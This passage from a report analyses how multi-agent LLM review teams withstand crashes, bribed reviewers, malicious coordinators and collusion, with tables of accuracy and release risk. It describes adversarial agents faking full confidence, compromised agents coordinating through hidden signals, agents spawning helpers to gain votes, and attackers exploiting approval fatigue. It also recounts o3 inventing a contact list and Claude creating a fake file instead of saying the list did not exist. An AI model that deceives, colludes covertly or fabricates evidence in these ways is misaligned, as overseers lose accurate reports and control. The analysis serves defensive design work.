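Lee and colleagues compared their protocol with CP-WBFT in groups of seven: four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary sent a stored answer to a different question. It also claimed a confidence of 1.0 when the group used CP-WBFT. The last test had three adversaries and no weak agents. The table shows results for the complete graph, where the group's answer is the majority vote after six rounds.

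| Test and strong model | Strong agents before discussion | Group with CP-WBFT | Group with Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol, three adversaries | 100% | 10% | 93% |

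One false claim of full confidence was enough to ruin CP-WBFT, because its rules make agents follow their most confident neighbour. It probably kept some accuracy on the MATH problems because honest agents often claimed full confidence too, so the number of supporters broke the tie.

Self-Anchored Consensus was much more robust, but it mostly preserved the answers the strong agents already had. On the MATH problems, the group did no better than one strong agent alone. On HMMT-25, a mathematics competition, discussion made the result worse. Each of the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, so an immediate majority vote would have scored 100% and avoided 84 of the 91 calls.

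The adversary was also easy to filter out, because an answer to a different question is obviously wrong. Lee and colleagues did not test plausible lies, such as the arguments that Ju and colleagues trained their attacker to write.

### A receiver that cannot judge

Filtering works only if the receiver can recognise a good answer. On the MATH problems, six rounds of advice from four strong neighbours raised the weak agents' accuracy only from 26% to 34%. Weak agents gained more on MATH-500, from 42% to 55%, but remained well below the strong agents' 72%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers a low score, discard them and stay wrong.

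The older methods for numbers don't have this difficulty, because all agents agree on which of two temperatures is higher and can discard extreme values without knowing the true temperature. A language model's score for an answer is only an opinion, and it can contain the same mistake as the answer. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used language models as judges, each judge tended to overestimate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

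Suppose six release reviewers run on the same model and all miss code that deletes users' files, while a seventh finds it. Each of the six checks the update again, still sees no problem, and gives the seventh's warning a low score. With F = 1 or higher, all six discard the only correct report, although no reviewer is malicious. They would be less likely to discard the warning if the seventh attached a test they could run.

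## Which structure suits which threat?

Developers should choose a release team's structure according to which part is most likely to fail. If they trust the supervisor but not the workers, a hierarchy is hard to corrupt and sends fewer messages than a peer-to-peer group. If they suspect the supervisor, a peer-to-peer group is safer.

The table applies this reasoning to ten threats. It labels a claim "proved" if a theorem covers it, "measured" if an experiment supports it, and "argued" if it follows only from the design or a calculation. The proofs guarantee only that honest agents agree, so the answer they agree on can still be wrong.

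| Threat | Structure that holds best | Cheapest reinforcement | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker crash | Peer-to-peer group with a quorum (proved) | Agents share findings and reasons early (measured) | The team loses what the agent hadn't shared |
| Coordinator or board crash | Peer-to-peer group (proved) | In other structures, a standby with a recent copy of the state (argued) | Old and new coordinators give conflicting orders |
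| Message loss | Peer-to-peer group (argued) | A second route from each worker to the decider (measured) | One fault hits both routes |
| Silent wrong answer | Hierarchy with several workers per job (measured) | An ordinary program that runs the tests (measured) | Errors that no test covers |
| Correlated error | None (measured) | A second source of evidence (argued) | Different models make the same mistake |
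| Malicious ordinary member | Hierarchy or blackboard with an honest centre (proved) | A vote before any discussion (argued) | The member tips a close vote |
| Malicious coordinator | Peer-to-peer group (proved) | A publishing program that requires other agents' signatures (argued) | The coordinator blocks releases or leaks code |
| False entries that persist | Pipeline or hierarchy without shared memory (argued) | A check before entries reach shared memory (measured) | Agents copy an entry before anyone removes it |
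| Invented identities | Hierarchy with a fixed list of workers (argued) | A cryptographic key for each approved agent (argued) | Whoever controls the list can add agents |
| Collusion | Peer-to-peer group with a Byzantine-tolerant protocol (proved) | Separate administrators for the agents (argued) | More agents collude than the protocol can withstand |

An honest supervisor or board contains a malicious member by preventing equivocation, but it becomes the weakest point if an attacker controls it.

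The entry for message loss is based on tests of the direct route that Zhou and colleagues added to their chain. When messages never arrived, this route rescued 584 failed runs and caused no new failures.

Collusion doesn't lower the number of traitors that a Byzantine-tolerant protocol can withstand, because the theorems already assume that traitors can coordinate perfectly. It does more harm when a team treats matching verdicts as independent evidence. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that coordinate through harmless-looking messages and then appear to agree independently. Rewording messages in transit can block many of these hidden signals, but it doesn't stop agents that received the same plan before they started.

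### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues' four starting positions show why a structure can be a good choice against one attacker but a poor one against another.

| Attacker's position | Example | Effect of the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | A misleading comment in a library | Small if all seven agents read the library |
| User | A developer who slants the request | Small, because every structure starts from the request |
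| Member | A bribed reviewer | Large: an honest centre or a quorum can contain it |
| Infrastructure | A corrupted supervisor, board or message router | Large: a group of equals has no supervisor or board to corrupt, but it may still share a router |

When the threat is outside content, agents' permissions matter more than their votes. Yang and colleagues describe a version of the confused deputy problem in which trusted agents relay outside text to one that can run code or send email. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends against giving all agents equal authority. A group of equals can still follow this advice, because agents can have equal votes without equal permissions. For example, all seven reviewers could vote on the release even if none of them could publish it.

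El Mir and colleagues placed a liar at the centre or the edge of a star network in a four-player cooperation game. Honest players cooperated 13% of the time when the liar was the hub and 28% when it was at the edge, compared with 50% when everyone saw every message. Players who knew they were in a star cooperated only 24% of the time even without a liar, so a liar at the edge seems to have done no extra damage. El Mir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the star and the liar multiply each other's effects.

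Less cooperation didn't necessarily hurt the honest players, because the liar made full cooperation impossible. They earned 2.6 points per round when the liar was at the hub, 2.2 when it was at the edge and 1.5 when everyone saw every message. The game is therefore weak evidence about release decisions, and Dolev's theorem is a stronger reason to worry about a malicious supervisor.

A claim that a team can withstand a certain fraction of malicious agents also depends on what counts as an agent. Yang and colleagues call such claims incomplete unless the system controls which agents can join and defines how much trust new agents inherit. Suppose the bribed reviewer can start helper agents that each get a vote. If it starts two, the attacker controls three of nine agents instead of one of seven. Under the classical limit, nine agents can withstand only two malicious ones, so the guarantee no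 longer applies. The team could prevent this by making helpers share their creator's vote.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends linking every agent to a responsible person or organisation. Other agents could then recognise when several votes come from one source. The report cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Most tests avoid the problem of one source adding many agents. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 fixed the membership in advance, and the other two let agents start only a limited number of new ones.

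### One careless reviewer, one bribed reviewer

A careless reviewer who doesn't notice that an update deletes files gives every agent the same mistaken verdict that it is safe. A reviewer bribed by an attacker to get the update released can also invent evidence, tell different agents different things and adapt to the team's checks.

With n agents, a message takes n − 1 steps to travel the length of a chain. A supervisor needs 2(n − 1) messages to contact every worker and receive a reply from each. A round in which every agent writes to every other takes n(n − 1) messages. If each agent writes to a blackboard once and reads it once, there are 2n operations.

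| Structure | Messages among seven agents | Reviewers needed per job | What a bribed agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 6 | 3 | Approve the update alone if it is the only agent at the last stage |
| Hierarchy | 12 | 3, plus the supervisor | Mislead the supervisor as a worker, or decide alone as the supervisor |
| Peer-to-peer group | 42 per round | 3 against carelessness; 4 against bribery, or 3 with signatures and a deadline | Persuade others, block a unanimous vote or tip a close one |
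| Blackboard | 14 reads and writes | 3, plus an honest board | Put false evidence in front of every agent |

The reviewer counts hold only if all reviewers examine the same evidence and the honest majority is right. They hardly differ between structures, because outvoting one bad reviewer always takes at least two good ones. The total number of agents depends much more on how many jobs need this protection. A seven-stage pipeline with three agents per stage needs 21 agents, and a hierarchy that covers the same seven jobs needs 22. The pipeline would also send 54 messages between stages instead of six, because all three agents at each stage write to all three at the next.

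A bribed reviewer can send different verdicts to different agents, so a peer-to-peer group needs a second round in which the agents relay the verdicts they received. The two rounds take 84 messages if every agent bundles its reports. The group doesn't need the second round if the reviewer is only careless, because a careless reviewer tells everyone the same thing.

However, message counts can be a misleading guide to cost. Ordinary software can send 84 short signed verdicts for almost no money, but long reviews cost more because a language model has to read them. If each review is 1,000 words long, a supervisor with six workers reads 6,000 words, while seven agents that all read one another's reviews read 42,000 words in total.

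The minimum number of reviewers also leaves no room for honest mistakes. Suppose the update is harmful, each honest reviewer independently misses the problem 10% of the time, and the majority decides. The table shows how often the team releases the update.

| Reviewers | All honest | One bribed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

With three honest reviewers, one mistake is harmless, but if one reviewer is bribed, a mistake by either of the others releases the update. A team worried about bribery therefore has good reason to use five or seven reviewers.

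Against carelessness, extra reviewers achieve less if mistakes have shared causes. They would probably be more useful if they examined different evidence.

An automatic test could catch both reviewers' false verdicts by checking whether the update would delete real data, without deleting any. It works against bribery only if the bribed reviewer can't alter the test or its result.

### A supervisor with duplicated workers

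Developers can combine structures to protect only the parts of a system that need it. A supervisor with six workers could assign three to check for lost user data and one to each of three less dangerous jobs. The team would cover four jobs with the usual 12 messages, and one bad worker couldn't decide the result of the data-loss check.

This arrangement fails if the three workers rely on the same misleading test log, or if the supervisor ignores the majority. It also leaves the other three jobs without a second opinion. The supervisor should therefore duplicate the job where a mistake could do the most damage, not the one that looks hardest.

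### A quorum before irreversible actions

A team can work as a hierarchy most of the time and require a vote only before an action it can't undo. The supervisor would assign work as usual, but the publishing program would accept the update only with signed approvals from five of the seven agents, so the supervisor couldn't publish it alone. If the agents send their votes directly to this program, the vote adds just seven messages.

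Requiring five of the seven agents to approve a release makes harmful releases rarer but delays more safe ones, for example when one agent is compromised and votes for the wrong verdict while each honest agent independently votes wrongly 10% of the time.

| Approvals required | Harmful update released | Safe update held back |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.1% | 11% |

The higher threshold suits an action that could destroy data better than it suits an urgent security patch.

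The vote adds little if the agents read only the supervisor's summary, because one false summary could mislead them all. It also can't undo earlier harm. A worker might send the unreleased code to an outside service before the team votes, so the team has to identify every irreversible action.

Adding human approval creates another weakness. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a US government request for information, describes approval fatigue. Splitting a task among five agents can mean a person receives five permission requests instead of one and may start approving them without reading them. An attacker could wait for a busy period. Some systems also approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit a harmful update on a Friday evening. The publishing program should reject any request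 still unanswered at its deadline.

The Australian report recommends reserving human review for risky or irreversible actions and limiting how many decisions each reviewer handles. It also suggests putting known errors into the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The release team could occasionally submit harmless test updates with planted faults and measure how often reviewers approve them.

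### A signed, append-only board under a supervisor

Workers can also post their signed reports to a board where nobody can edit them, while the supervisor still assigns the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar combination, in which groups share evidence through a blackboard but control messages pass only between supervisors and the agents under them. It suggests blackboards for investigations in which one discovery should redirect all the other reviewers. For example, a report of lost files could prompt the security and code reviewers to change what they examine.

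With six workers and a supervisor, the board adds at most 14 reads and writes to the hierarchy's 12 messages. It prevents the supervisor from secretly rewriting a report, lets each worker check that its own report has appeared, and allows a replacement to pick up the work if the supervisor crashes. But the supervisor can still ignore the evidence and approve the update, unless the publishing program also requires a quorum.

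The board can also lead the whole team to accept one agent's mistake as fact. The Australian report describes such a case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

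A signature would have shown that Claude created the file, but not whether the file was based on a real list. The agents also needed a record of the evidence for the file and an instruction to check that evidence. The mistake spread even though the models came from different companies.

Permanent records also make cleanup harder. Jing and colleagues note that restoring a system to an earlier state is much harder once agents share memory. After removing a bribed reviewer, the team would have to mark the reviewer's entries as false, find every conclusion that depends on them and repeat the affected work.

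### What official and institutional guidance recommends

The Australian report divides systems by whether one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations follow shared rules, or the agents have no common authority. It doesn't recommend a particular structure, but this distinction affects which one is suitable. A single company can appoint a supervisor, keep a membership list and replace a bad agent. If the seven reviewers belong to seven companies, each may refuse to accept another company's supervisor, so a group of equals with signed records becomes more attractive despite its drawbacks.

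Much of the report's advice applies to any structure. It recommends separating duties, so that no agent can both propose and approve an important action, and rechecking an agent's authority each time it takes such an action. For group decisions, it suggests having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. It also recommends testing the whole team with deliberate faults, such as missing agents and corrupted reports, because agents that work safely alone may fail when combined.

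The advice to use different models has weaker support. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often share wrong answers, but mixing model families did little to reduce shared errors in tests by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues. Different models may still be worth using, but they can't replace a separate source of evidence.

The Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation that prepared the government report, had compared four arrangements of agents a year earlier. Its paper, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), rated how exposed each arrangement was to six kinds of failure.

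| Arrangement | High exposure | Some exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Spreading errors | None listed |
| Supervisor with specialised workers | Spreading errors, miscommunication, shared weaknesses | Conformity, misjudging other agents, conflicting goals |
| Group that works on one problem | Spreading errors, miscommunication, shared weaknesses, conformity, misjudging other agents | Conflicting goals |
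| Independent agents with separate tasks | All six | None listed |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results. They favour a supervisor over a group of equals, but they focus on unreliable agents and leave out attackers, so they don't contradict the proof that a group of equals can withstand a malicious member in any position. The 2025 report does warn that a supervisor's limitations can affect the whole team, because the workers usually can't see the full task. It doesn't rate pipelines or blackboards separately.

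General security guidelines leave gaps as well. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 sets of guidelines against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and the best set, from the security organisation OWASP, received 65.3%. That figure may overstate its coverage, because the three-point scale appears to start at one, which would give guidelines that covered none of the threats a score of 33%. The percentage also depends on how well the list of threats, which the researchers compiled with help from generative AI, reflects real attacks.

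### The case for a single agent

The 2025 Gradient Institute report points out that a team inherits every weakness of its individual agents and adds new ones. A single agent can't lose a supervisor or messages to other agents, and no other agent can mislead it. It can keep the code, the test results and its own reasoning together, and investigators have only one agent's record to read. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, single agents also failed about as often as hierarchies and peer-to-peer groups.

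The 2026 report recommends considering a fixed sequence of model calls before using autonomous agents. Few of the companies consulted for it deliberately build systems of connected agents. In some narrowly designed systems that pass work between agents, only one agent is active at a time and it receives all the original information, which leaves little room for miscommunication.

For a routine update, one capable agent could read the code while an ordinary program runs the tests. The publishing program would release a version only if the agent approved it and it passed the tests. A bribed agent couldn't publish an update that failed the tests, though it could approve one with a fault the tests don't cover.

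A second reviewer would help with such faults. If the team releases an update only when both reviewers approve it, and each honest reviewer misses a harmful update 10% of the time, a bribed reviewer gets that update through 10% of the time instead of always. With a majority vote among three reviewers, one of them bribed, it would get through 19% of the time. However, requiring both approvals causes more delays. If honest reviewers also reject safe updates 10% of the time, two honest reviewers would hold back 19% of safe updates, and a bribed one could block every release.
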